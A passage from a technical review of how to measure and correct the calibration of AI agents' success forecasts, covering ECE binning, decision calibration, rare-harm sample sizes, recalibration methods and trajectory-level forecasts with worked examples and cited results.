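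B's smaller errors can also be costly when a formula sets the threshold. If a failure costs 600 instead of 200, the threshold rises to about 92%. B's highest forecast is 90%, so the gate would hold back all 100 actions. Yet 95% of the actions forecast at 90% succeed, and running them would earn 1,400.

With calibrated forecasts, a developer can also predict gains and losses before seeing any outcomes. Suppose B's probabilities have been corrected to 95% and 20%, and the agent then proposes 1,000 new actions, 600 of them marked 95%. Under the original costs, the developer can expect a gain of 37.5 on each of those 600, or 22,500 in total. A second user with different costs can use the same forecasts to set a threshold and calculate an expected result. This works only while new actions resemble the old ones, and calibration can fail after deployment.

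### How binning changes the result

ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. Suppose an agent gives 50 actions a 70% chance of success, and 45 succeed. It gives another 50 a 90% chance, and 35 succeed. If the two groups are in separate bins, each is off by 20 percentage points and the ECE is 0.20. If they share a bin, the average forecast and the success rate are both 80%, so the ECE is 0, even though the agent gave the higher probability to the group that succeeded less often.

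Narrow bins have the opposite problem of exaggerating miscalibration, because the success rate over a handful of outcomes rarely matches even a correct probability. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten actions an 80% chance of success, the actual success rate will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average. These gaps can't cancel across bins, because ECE ignores their direction. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that made B's 100 forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.04, so B's 0.06 is weak evidence of miscalibration. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested on 100 tasks had errors of up to 0.77, far more than chance could produce, but the difference between Claude Opus 4.5's 0.38 before the work and 0.37 after it is small enough to be chance.

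Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The standard method, with 15 bins of equal width, was most biased when the model was perfectly calibrated. The bias can lead developers to choose the wrong correction. In a test on ten image classifiers, choosing among three correction methods by the standard measure gave the best one only three times. An alternative measure puts the same number of cases in every bin and adds bins until the success rate no longer rises steadily with confidence. Choosing by that measure gave the best method seven times.

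Bins with equal numbers of cases also suit agents better than bins of equal width because modern models tend to state high confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that most forecasts therefore land in the last few equal-width bins. A bin from 90% to 100% groups a 1% risk with a 9% risk, and many gates operate in that range.

No method of measuring ECE is safe in every case. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no estimator can be accurate for all possible patterns of error, however much data it uses. Their own measure avoids bins. It sorts the forecasts by size and multiplies each forecast's error by its neighbour's:

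$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-p_i)(y_{i+1}-p_{i+1})$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, the positive and negative products of neighbouring errors balance out. If the agent is overconfident in some range, neighbours there tend to err in the same direction, so their products are positive. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and for four or more forecasts its expected value is zero only under perfect calibration. It can still miss an error that flips direction very rapidly between nearby forecasts. The general guarantee is also loose: with 10,000 forecasts, it puts the estimate within 0.03 of its expected value with 95% confidence. A squared error of 0.03 corresponds to forecasts that are typically off by about 17 percentage points.

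### Scores for whole distributions

Binning becomes much harder when a forecast covers several outcomes. With the four outcome classes of the database clean-up, an agent that rounds every probability to the nearest 10% can still produce 286 different distributions, and each would need its own bin. *V-ECE* (2026) identifies this poor scaling as a weakness of histograms and instead trains a classifier to predict outcomes from the forecasts. A developer can also check each class separately, which requires far less data but can miss errors that appear only when the class probabilities are considered together.

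For quantities such as a bill, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It compares the forecast curve $F(x)$, the predicted probability that the result is at or below $x$, with a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual result $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

Suppose an agent rents computing power, and the bill is equally likely to be \$10 or \$30. A forecast with those probabilities has a CRPS of 5 for either bill. A forecast of only the average, \$20, has a CRPS of 10 for either bill, because the CRPS of a single predicted value is its absolute error. CRPS is a proper scoring rule and rewards both calibration and concentration.

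A separate check tests calibration alone. For each action, the developer calculates the share of the forecast distribution that lay at or below the actual result. If the forecasts are calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of results fall in each tenth of their forecast distributions. Too many shares near both 0 and 1 mean that the forecasts are too narrow, as the models' intervals for news events were. Too many near 1 alone mean that the agent consistently predicts too low, and too many near 0 alone mean that it predicts too high.

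Raeth and Ludwig call this a weak check because it covers only the average over all forecasts. Suppose an agent overestimates the bill for small jobs and underestimates it for large ones, so that actual bills fall evenly over the lower half of the predicted range for small jobs and evenly over the upper half for large jobs. With equal numbers of each, the combined results look perfectly even, although the forecasts are wrong for both.

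### Whether users can rely on a forecast

A general score weighs errors in a fixed way, and a particular user may care about different ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore define calibration by what happens when someone acts on the forecast. Let $\hat p$ be the forecast, $\delta$ the rule that picks an action from it, and $\ell$ the loss. The forecast is decision-calibrated for a set of users if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p))\big]$$

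for every loss in the set and every rule that is best for some user in it. The left side is the average loss if outcomes $\hat Y$ followed the forecast, and the right side is the average loss with the real outcomes $Y$. When the two agree, each user can predict their average loss correctly, and no user would do better by switching to a rule designed for someone else in the set.

The customer clean-ups show why the set of users matters. Suppose the agent correctly forecasts a 95% chance of success but puts the chance of permanent loss at 0.03% when it is 0.06%. The first company expects to gain about 7.6 per clean-up but loses about 22.4. The second company, for which a permanent loss costs only 1,000, expects 22.35 and gets 22.2. The forecast is nearly decision-calibrated for the second company and badly wrong for the first, although the ECE of the confidence score is 0 in both cases.

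Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm for correcting forecasts when users choose among $K$ actions. It searches for the division of the forecasts into $K$ groups, one per action, with the largest differences between forecasts and outcomes within the groups. It then shifts the forecasts in each group by their average error and repeats the process until no large mismatch remains.

One test of the correction used a model that sorts skin lesions into seven categories, for a hospital that must decide whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's actual losses were generally much larger than the forecasts implied. Afterwards, the two almost matched. In a test with 500 randomly generated loss functions, the correction clearly improved predictions of the loss but only slightly reduced the loss itself, so users benefited mainly from knowing what loss to expect.

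The search is the difficult part. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that checking decision calibration can require an impractical amount of computation, though only a modest amount of data. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search. The computational difficulty grows with the number of outcome classes, so it matters more for a classifier with 1,000 categories than for a gate with four.

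*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who knows nothing about the users' costs. It compares each user's results with what that user would have got from the long-run average alone. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall that any user with bounded costs could suffer.

A good Brier score does not protect users from such a shortfall. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, an event happens half the time. A forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Suppose a user wins 0.9 or loses 0.1 by betting on the event, and wins 0.1 or loses 0.9 by betting against it. Over 100 rounds, a user who relies on the long-run average bets on the event every time and earns 40. A user who follows the forecaster earns only 30, because they bet against the event in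 the ten rounds when the forecaster wrongly says 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded scoring rule has this weakness. Good calibration does protect users, because no user's total shortfall can exceed four times the total calibration error.

Calibration guarantees this protection, but forecasts can provide it without being calibrated. For example, someone could change each of a set of calibrated 50% forecasts by a different tiny amount. Exact calibration would then fail, because each forecast value would have only one outcome, either 0 or 1, which can't match a value near 50%. Users' decisions would hardly change. For yes-or-no events, a developer can also estimate how much the worst-affected user could lose, to within a factor of two, by checking a simple score for each possible threshold.

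Forecaster B passes this test. For thresholds below 30% or above 90%, a gate makes the same decisions with B as with A. For thresholds in between, it does better with B. So B's U-calibration error is zero even though its ECE is 0.06. But A's U-calibration error is also zero, because A's forecast is the long-run average. A U-calibration error of zero shows that relying on a forecast is no worse than ignoring it, so a developer still needs a score such as Brier or AUROC to find out whether the forecast helps.

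When there are several outcomes, checking calibration for each one separately is not enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome and still fail some users who care about combinations of outcomes.

Raeth and Ludwig's weather study, in which the better model for a grower depended on the crop, also found a difference between models for heat warnings that the general scores did not reveal. At ten days ahead, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 9% lower. The models differed little for wind farms, which must choose among 11 amounts of power to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as the general score does.

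They also explain why the rankings diverge. Any set of costs defines a proper scoring rule, in which a forecast's score is the cost to someone who acts on it. Choosing CRPS therefore means accepting its implicit costs, which may give little weight to the temperatures at which a crop dies.

Their main measure is the gap between expected and actual cost, which they calculate for each forecast and then average. Even a perfect forecast of an uncertain event leaves a gap on any one day, so the measure partly rewards forecasts for being more certain. The costs that users actually incurred are better evidence.

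### Testing a distribution where it changes the choice

An average over all forecasts may hide errors in the few that affect a decision. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, looked for such errors in distributional reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error and predict a full distribution of the reward that will follow each action. Prasad trained 33 agents on three simplified Atari games, using three algorithms.

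Prasad began the audit by finding moments when the forecasts for the two best actions crossed, meaning that one action's bad outcomes were worse than the other's and its good outcomes were better. A user who avoids large losses can prefer a different action from a user who wants the highest average only at these moments. Prasad restarted the game from each one 2,000 times per action and compared the distributions of actual outcomes with the predicted ones.

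The reruns refuted between 40% and 95% of the largest 2% of predicted differences in risk, depending on the game and the algorithm. Across 1,617 moments with predicted differences of all sizes, the reruns confirmed none of the differences after a correction for the number of tests. With one algorithm in Breakout, a fifth of the largest predicted differences came after the player had lost the ball, when every possible future gave the same reward.

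A faulty test could have produced this result, so Prasad built a control in which the risks were real. At each step of a corridor, the agent chose between a sure reward and a gamble with the same average reward. In this control, the same audit confirmed 97% of the moments, and the agents' forecasts tracked the true risk closely.

The effect on decisions varied. Prasad measured how often each method picked the action with the better average over its worst 10% of outcomes, looking only at the moments with the largest predicted differences. In Breakout, choosing by one algorithm's distributions picked that action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the highest mean. In Seaquest, the same two methods picked it 34% and 63% of the time. Prasad found no signal that a user could have used to tell which situation they were in.

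Two earlier versions of the audit had flaws that could recur whenever someone reruns an agent's tasks. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every rerun had the same future and all risk appeared to be false. The second used only 200 reruns per action, which was so few that chance differences seemed to confirm two-thirds of the predictions.

These failure rates come from small games and a training method in which forecasts are trained partly on the agent's own later forecasts, so they don't show how often a language model's forecasts would fail. But the audit is evidence against trusting a forecast just because it is a distribution. A developer could apply the same procedure to the database agent by picking out the clean-ups where the distribution and the confidence score lead to opposite decisions, and running those on copies of the tables.

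### How much data rare harm needs

If an agent has run many times without causing a disaster, the developer can calculate how high the true rate could still be. With a rate of $p$ per action, the chance of no disaster in $n$ independent actions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The most obvious estimate of an agent's disaster rate, the number of disasters divided by the number of actions, is zero until the first disaster happens. The rule of three gives an upper bound instead. After n actions without a disaster, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so an agent needs about 30,000 such actions to show that its rate is below one in 10,000. If one disaster occurs, the total rises to about 47,000 actions, with no further disasters. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling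 design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with an influential discussion of the problem in 1983 and describes similar methods in medicine and safety certification.

Current tests of AI systems are too small for rates this low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed public sets of prompts that try to make models produce harmful output. The largest had 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result would show only that the rate is below about one in 700. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass a test of 313 prompts 73% of the time. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, has the more modest goal of showing that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time, with a few hundred runs planned per condition.

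For the first company's customer clean-ups, the break-even rate of permanent loss was about one in 2,700. Showing that an agent's rate is no higher would take roughly 8,100 clean-ups without a loss. Even an agent whose true rate was one in 10,000 would have about a 56% chance of causing at least one loss in that many clean-ups and failing the test. The clean-ups must also be independent and similar to those the agent will face later, so running the same ten tasks 810 times each would not meet the requirement.

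The sample size above is for measuring one average rate. Checking whether an agent can tell a one in 1,000 risk from a one in 10,000 risk would take a sample of that size for each level of risk.

### Correcting the probabilities

Developers usually correct miscalibrated scores by fitting a simple function to a log of past forecasts and outcomes. Three methods are common, and two of them work with the log-odds of the forecast, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to turn log-odds back into a probability, they are

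$$\text{temperature scaling: } \sigma(z/T) \qquad\qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \sigma(az+b)$$

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature $T$. A temperature above 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes every forecast away from it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest method for neural networks, and often the most effective. Platt scaling also fits a shift, $b$, that moves all the forecasts up or down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is the special case where $b = 0$. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines as the one that never decreases and has the smallest squared error on the logged data.

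For forecaster B, the best temperature is about 0.73, which moves the 90% forecasts to 95.4% and the 30% forecasts to 23.8%. Platt scaling adjusts two numbers, so it can match both observed rates, 95% and 20%, exactly. Isotonic regression reaches the same values by replacing each forecast with the success rate of its group. Both of these methods lower the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.070 by removing the reliability penalty without changing the resolution.

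Temperature scaling cannot move a forecast across 50%, because dividing the logit $z$ by a positive number does not change its sign. This limits how well it can correct overconfident agents. After finishing its coding tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave them an average 73% chance of success but had solved only 35%. No temperature could lower a 73% forecast to 35%, but Platt scaling can do so with a negative shift.

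Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. If the 30 actions with the highest scores all succeeded, it would raise their forecast to 100%, although by the rule of three their true failure rate could be as high as 10%. It also merges groups whose success rates fall as their scores rise. For the agent whose actions succeeded more often when it forecast 70% than when it forecast 90%, it would give every action 80%, so the forecasts would be calibrated but, like forecaster A's, of no use to a gate.

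None of these methods can add information that the original score lacks. Prasad fitted an isotonic correction to the distributional agents' predicted differences in risk. In the control, where the forecasts contained real information, the correction removed all the false predictions and kept 98% to 99% of the true ones. In the Atari games, the only correction that reduced the false predictions shrank the largest ones to between 12% and 22% of their size. The forecasts then no longer identified any real difference in risk, even though the correction would have looked successful to a developer who checked only calibration.

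In a distribution over outcome classes, each class's probability needs its own calibration check, because adjusting the probability of success does not show how failures are split among the other classes.

### Errors that averages hide

A confidence score can be calibrated across all tasks combined but miscalibrated for every type of task. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 clean-ups a 90% chance of success and 900 succeed. The ECE is 0, and none of the three corrections would change anything. But 855 of the 900 log clean-ups succeeded (95%), compared with 45 of the 100 customer-record clean-ups (45%). A gate with an 80% threshold would keep approving customer-record clean-ups, even though more than half of them fail.

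Correcting each group separately would fix this, giving 95% for logs and 45% for customer records. It would also improve discrimination, because the gate would receive different scores for the two kinds of task. However, the developer has to know which groups matter and have enough outcomes from each. With only 100 customer clean-ups, the 45% could easily be off by ten points, and dividing them further by company or type of command would soon leave some groups with no failures.

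Multicalibration, a stricter standard that Zhao and colleagues trace to 2018 work by Hébert-Johnson and others, requires calibration within every group that a computation of limited size can identify. These include overlapping groups and groups nobody thought to name. The guarantees still apply only to groups, not to individual cases. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about decision calibration. A hospital can rely on a decision-calibrated forecast to estimate its average loss over many patients, but it can't promise any one patient that their own expected loss is low.

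## Forecasting success over tasks of many steps

The user cares whether the whole task succeeds, so a gate needs a forecast for the whole trajectory as well as for the next step. Multiplying the confidence scores of the steps can give a badly wrong forecast for the trajectory, even when every score is calibrated.

### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated task forecast

Lin and colleagues use a fair coin to show that multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give the wrong probability of completing a task. An agent must succeed at two steps, and a single flip decides the outcome of both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 for each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 1/4. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed only on heads, and never if the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails.

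The confidence scores do not show how the outcomes of the steps are related. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. For the coin, this is 1/4 + $\rho$/4, which gives 1/2 when $\rho$ is 1 and 0 when it is -1. The range widens on longer tasks. If an agent takes 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the product is 36%. The true chance that every step succeeds is 95% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 0% if no run ever contains more than one failure.

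Multiplication does work if each probability takes account of what came before:

$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

If the coin makes both steps succeed together, the second step always succeeds after the first does, so the product is 1/2 × 1. The product is 1/2 × 0 if the steps exclude each other. These conditional probabilities are harder to estimate late in a task, because fewer runs get that far without an error. If each conditional probability is 95%, only about 108 of 300 logged runs will complete 20 steps without an error and can be used to estimate the probability for the 21st.

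Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They counted a step as correct if the simulation's built-in planner rated it as not taking the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all 20 were correct, but all 20 were correct in 62% of runs. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%. Correct steps therefore tended to occur in the same runs. This is partly because some games are harder than others, but a small positive correlation remained among repeated runs of the same game.

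Positive correlation between steps makes the product of their success probabilities too low, but the product of an agent's own confidence scores is usually too high because multiplication magnifies overconfidence. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence for each of four independent steps when the true rate is 80%. It is off by 15 percentage points per step, but by 40 points for the whole task, since the product is 81% and the true chance is 41%. Lin and colleagues found that calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions grew to 0.36 to 0.53 on chains of four unrelated questions. In the one set of chains where they detected a correlation between errors, overconfidence accounted for a gap of 0.468 and the correlation for only 0.048. A simple model trained to combine the same confidence scores removed most of the error.

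### Errors that the agent can undo

Multiplying step probabilities, even conditional ones, also assumes that one failed step fails the task. This is false for many agents because they retry. If a database query times out, the agent can run it again, and the timeout doesn't affect the result. Multiplication would be exact if a step counted as successful whenever the task could still succeed afterwards. But nobody can observe that during a run, so this definition only restates the forecasting problem.

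Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le that allows for recovery. It treats the agent as moving at random between a few states until it either succeeds or fails for good. Suppose that, at each step, an agent that is on track finishes the task with probability 20%, gets into trouble with probability 10% and otherwise stays on track. An agent in trouble gets back on track with probability 40%, fails for good with probability 20% and otherwise stays in trouble. The chances of eventual success from the two states satisfy

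$$r_{\text{on track}} = 0.2 + 0.7\,r_{\text{on track}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{trouble}}$$

$$r_{\text{trouble}} = 0.4\,r_{\text{on track}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{trouble}}$$

The solution gives a probability of success of 86% for an agent on track and 57% for one in trouble. If an agent in trouble could never recover, the first figure would fall to 67%. A developer can estimate the transition rates from a modest number of logged runs, but the forecast depends on choosing states that capture what affects success. This example has no step limit, but real agents often have one, so the states would also need to include the number of steps left.

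### Calibration at every checkpoint

A more direct approach is to forecast the final outcome at several checkpoints during the task and compare each forecast with what eventually happened. This requires no judgement about whether individual steps were correct. Let $Y$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\hat R_t$ be the forecast at step $t$. Lin and colleagues call the forecasts calibrated at the trajectory level if

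$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat R_t = r) = r$$

for every forecast value $r$ and at each step $t$ separately. Of the tasks that reach step 10 and receive a forecast of 70% there, about 70% should succeed, and the same should hold at step 40.

Lin and colleagues also propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pools the forecasts from all checkpoints, pairs each with the final outcome of its task, and calculates ECE on the pairs. Pooling makes TC-ECE weaker than the definition, because forecasts that are too low early in a task can cancel forecasts that are too high later. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step (the average forecast minus the success rate).

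Checkpoints from one task share an outcome, so 1,000 checkpoints from 300 tasks contain much less evidence than 1,000 separate tasks would. If a gate stops runs with a low forecast chance of success, the developer never learns how those runs would have ended. The developer should switch the gate off while collecting the data, or correct for the missing outcomes.

### What happened in real runs

Lin and colleagues first tested an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions. At each of up to six steps, the agent could search for a document or give its answer. It also reported its confidence in the current action and the probability that its final answer would be right. The runs produced 954 checkpoints, and the agent answered 66% of the questions correctly.

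The agent's stated probability of success had a TC-ECE of 0.125. At step 1, the average forecast was about 49% but 66% of the runs went on to succeed, a gap of -0.166. The gap rose at every step and reached +0.320 at step 6. Only 15 runs got that far, and two of them succeeded. The average forecast there was still about 45%, even though a run that is still going at the last permitted step will probably fail.

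Lin and colleagues then fitted a single isotonic correction to all the checkpoints. It cut the TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. A developer could correct each step separately, but 15 runs are too few to fit a reliable correction for step 6.

They also built a baseline that knew nothing except the step number. The table compares it with the agent's own signals.

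| Forecast of success | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated probability | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| The same after isotonic correction | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number alone | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Lin and colleagues could not establish a difference between the stated probability and the step number in how well they ranked the runs. But the product of step confidences ranked the runs better than the step number did.

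Correcting the forecasts required little data. With only 25 labelled runs, the isotonic correction and the step-number baseline each had a lower TC-ECE than the raw stated probability in about three-quarters of repeated trials. More labels did not improve their ranking.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, answered 72% of the same questions correctly, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice the weaker model's. It was overconfident at every step, by an average of 0.245 early on and 0.608 late, although the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Its stated probability ranked runs better than the step number did, but the step number was no better than guessing because most runs were short.

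For longer tasks, Lin and colleagues ran two smaller models in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, and Llama-3.1-8B made 416 attempts at the same games.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Gap over steps 1 to 10 | -0.117 | +0.301 |
| Gap over steps 41 to 50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| TC-ECE, stated probability | 0.209 | 0.650 |
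| TC-ECE, step number alone | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| AUROC, stated probability | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC, product of step confidences | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| AUROC, step number alone | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Here the step number predicted success better than the stated probability did on every measure. Successful runs tend to finish early, so success becomes less likely with each extra step. Qwen averaged 16 steps and a 97% success rate on the easiest type of task, and 46 steps and a 14% success rate on the hardest.

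Llama's stated probability of success ranked runs worse than chance, because high forecasts went with failure. Its average forecast rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to more than 83% in the last ten, where nearly all the remaining runs failed. An isotonic correction cut its TC-ECE to below 0.001 by giving almost every checkpoint the same forecast of 11%. Like forecaster A's, the corrected forecasts were calibrated but could not help a gate choose between runs.

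The agents' forecasts for the whole task were far too high, but their confidence in individual steps was too low throughout. Late in the task, it was too low by 0.31 for Qwen and 0.13 for Llama. A developer who checked only the step scores would conclude that these agents were too cautious.

Overconfidence late in a run appeared in all four combinations of model and task, but the long runs all came from small models in one simulation, so the results don't show how large the error would be for a leading model on a long task. Any developer can still run an easy test, which is to check whether an agent's forecast predicts success better than the step number alone. If it doesn't, there is no reason to compute the forecast for a gate.

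### Combining signals across steps

A developer can combine step scores in ways other than multiplying them. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) gives an example of two seven-step runs. The agent's confidence stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in the successful run, but in the failed run it dropped to 0.61 at the fourth step and then recovered. The table applies several combination rules to Mao's figures.

| Rule | Successful run | Failed run |
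|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Last step | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Minimum | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The drop barely changes the average, because six high scores outweigh one low one. The minimum and the product separate the runs clearly. But the product also falls as a run gets longer, so a long successful run can score below a short failed one. Mao proposes looking for patterns such as sudden drops and recording the kind of action each score belongs to, since low confidence in a search may mean something different from low confidence in a calculation.

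In larger tests, no simple rule worked reliably. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared rules on five models and four sets of tasks in which an agent uses tools over several turns. One set came from BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark. The other three came from τ²-bench and simulate customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Each action was scored by the probability the model gave to the action's text, and the scores were then combined in four ways. The table shows AUROC on the telecoms tasks for the three models with at least 20 successes and 20 failures.

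| Rule | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Minimum | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Last step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Each model has a different best rule, and the best rule for one can be worse than guessing for another. In the main comparison, 91 of 240 combinations of probability score, rule, model and task set had an AUROC below 0.5. Many of these results could be due to chance, since the airline set has only 50 tasks, but 21 were clearly below 0.5. A developer who copies a rule from another system could therefore build a gate that stops the better runs.

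Bouchard and Chauhan also tested methods that score the whole run. In one, the model reads the transcript up to its final action and judges whether the task succeeded. In others, the agent attempts the task three more times, and the score measures how much the attempts agree. Depending on the method, attempts agree if they use the same set of tools, end with similar messages, or reach the same outcome as judged by a second model. The table gives the average AUROC of the best version of each method.

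| Method | Extra computation | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the actions' text | None | 0.628 |
| The model judges its own transcript | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement on outcome, judged by a model | Three more runs and three model calls | 0.686 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three more runs and six small checks | 0.603 |

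These averages overstate how well the methods work, because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best version of each method separately for each model and set of tasks after seeing the results. This helps the text probabilities most, as they come in the most versions. On the three customer-service sets, the best single rule for text probabilities averaged only 0.53. Self-judgement is therefore the best choice among the methods that need little compute, although it too failed in some cases. On the airline tasks, one form of it had an AUROC of 0.66 for MiniMax-M3 but 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B.

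Agreement between runs can be a poor predictor of success when an agent usually fails. On the telecoms tasks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and agreement on the outcome had an AUROC of 0.34. With so many failures, two attempts that agreed had often failed in the same way.

Agreement between runs is also hard to use in a gate during a task. Measuring it takes repeated complete runs, and an agent can't keep emailing a real customer to produce them, so a developer would need a safe copy of the environment. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a version that a gate could use mid-run, keeping the transcript fixed and resampling only the next action. On the airline tasks with gpt-4o-mini, its AUROC was at most 0.588.

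### Learning how to combine the signals

If the best rule varies, a developer can learn one from past runs. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of a whole run. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, then predicts success. One version drops features that add little. Zhang and colleagues chose this simple model because labelled runs are expensive, and with 100 to 400 of them it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks.

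The table gives the calibration error, with AUROC in brackets, on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

| Forecast | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 (0.655) | 0.454 (0.593) | 0.656 (0.614) |
| Average probability, last step | 0.101 (0.699) | 0.424 (0.614) | 0.686 (0.604) |
| Average probability, whole run | 0.110 (0.692) | 0.414 (0.649) | 0.685 (0.551) |
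| Last step after temperature scaling | 0.071 (0.698) | 0.139 (0.610) | 0.436 (0.628) |
| Trained on selected features | 0.068 (0.752) | 0.102 (0.706) | 0.031 (0.644) |

The largest improvement, on HLE, probably owes little to the 48 features. As with the coding agents, temperature scaling can't correct an agent that is confident and usually wrong. Logistic regression can lower every forecast at once, but so could Platt scaling of a single score, which Zhang and colleagues did not include as a baseline. AUROC is better evidence that the features matter. It rose by about 0.05 over the best simple score on SimpleQA and GPQA, but by less than 0.02 on HLE.

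Which features mattered depended on the task. On GPQA, the first and last steps had most of the weight, while on SimpleQA the weight was spread across the whole run. This may explain why the trained forecasts transferred unevenly. A version trained on SimpleQA had an error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself. The same version had an error of 0.304 on GPQA, three times that of one trained on GPQA. A version trained on multiple-choice questions had an error of 0.504 on HLE.

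A version trained on seven datasets together was also tested on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that need planning and tools. It had seen no GAIA runs, but its error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA. It was worse at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.647 compared with 0.686. A developer with no logs could start from a general version like this and retrain it as runs accumulate. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on finished runs.

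### Actions that should lower uncertainty

All the fixed rules treat a question to the user like any other step, although a good question should leave the agent less uncertain than before. Oh and colleagues make this criticism in a framework that describes the uncertainty of a whole trajectory as a sum:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[U(\text{action}_i) + U(\text{observation}_i)\big]$$

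Entropy is never negative, so a running total of it cannot fall. An average can fall, but it still ignores what kind of action the agent took. Oh and colleagues tested averages on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69. On the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

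In a proposal first published in February 2026, Oh and colleagues let some actions reduce the total uncertainty. An action qualifies if it gathers information from the user or a tool and is grounded in the facts of the conversation. It lowers the total by the amount of information the reply gives about the user's original request. Private reasoning and actions that change something, such as booking a flight, still add uncertainty.

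In the email example, suppose the two Sams are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The agent could word its question in four equally likely ways, which adds 2 bits, and the user's reply adds 1 more. A plain sum rises from 1 bit to 4, even though the reply has settled which Sam to email. Under the proposal, the reply subtracts 1 bit and the total falls to 0.

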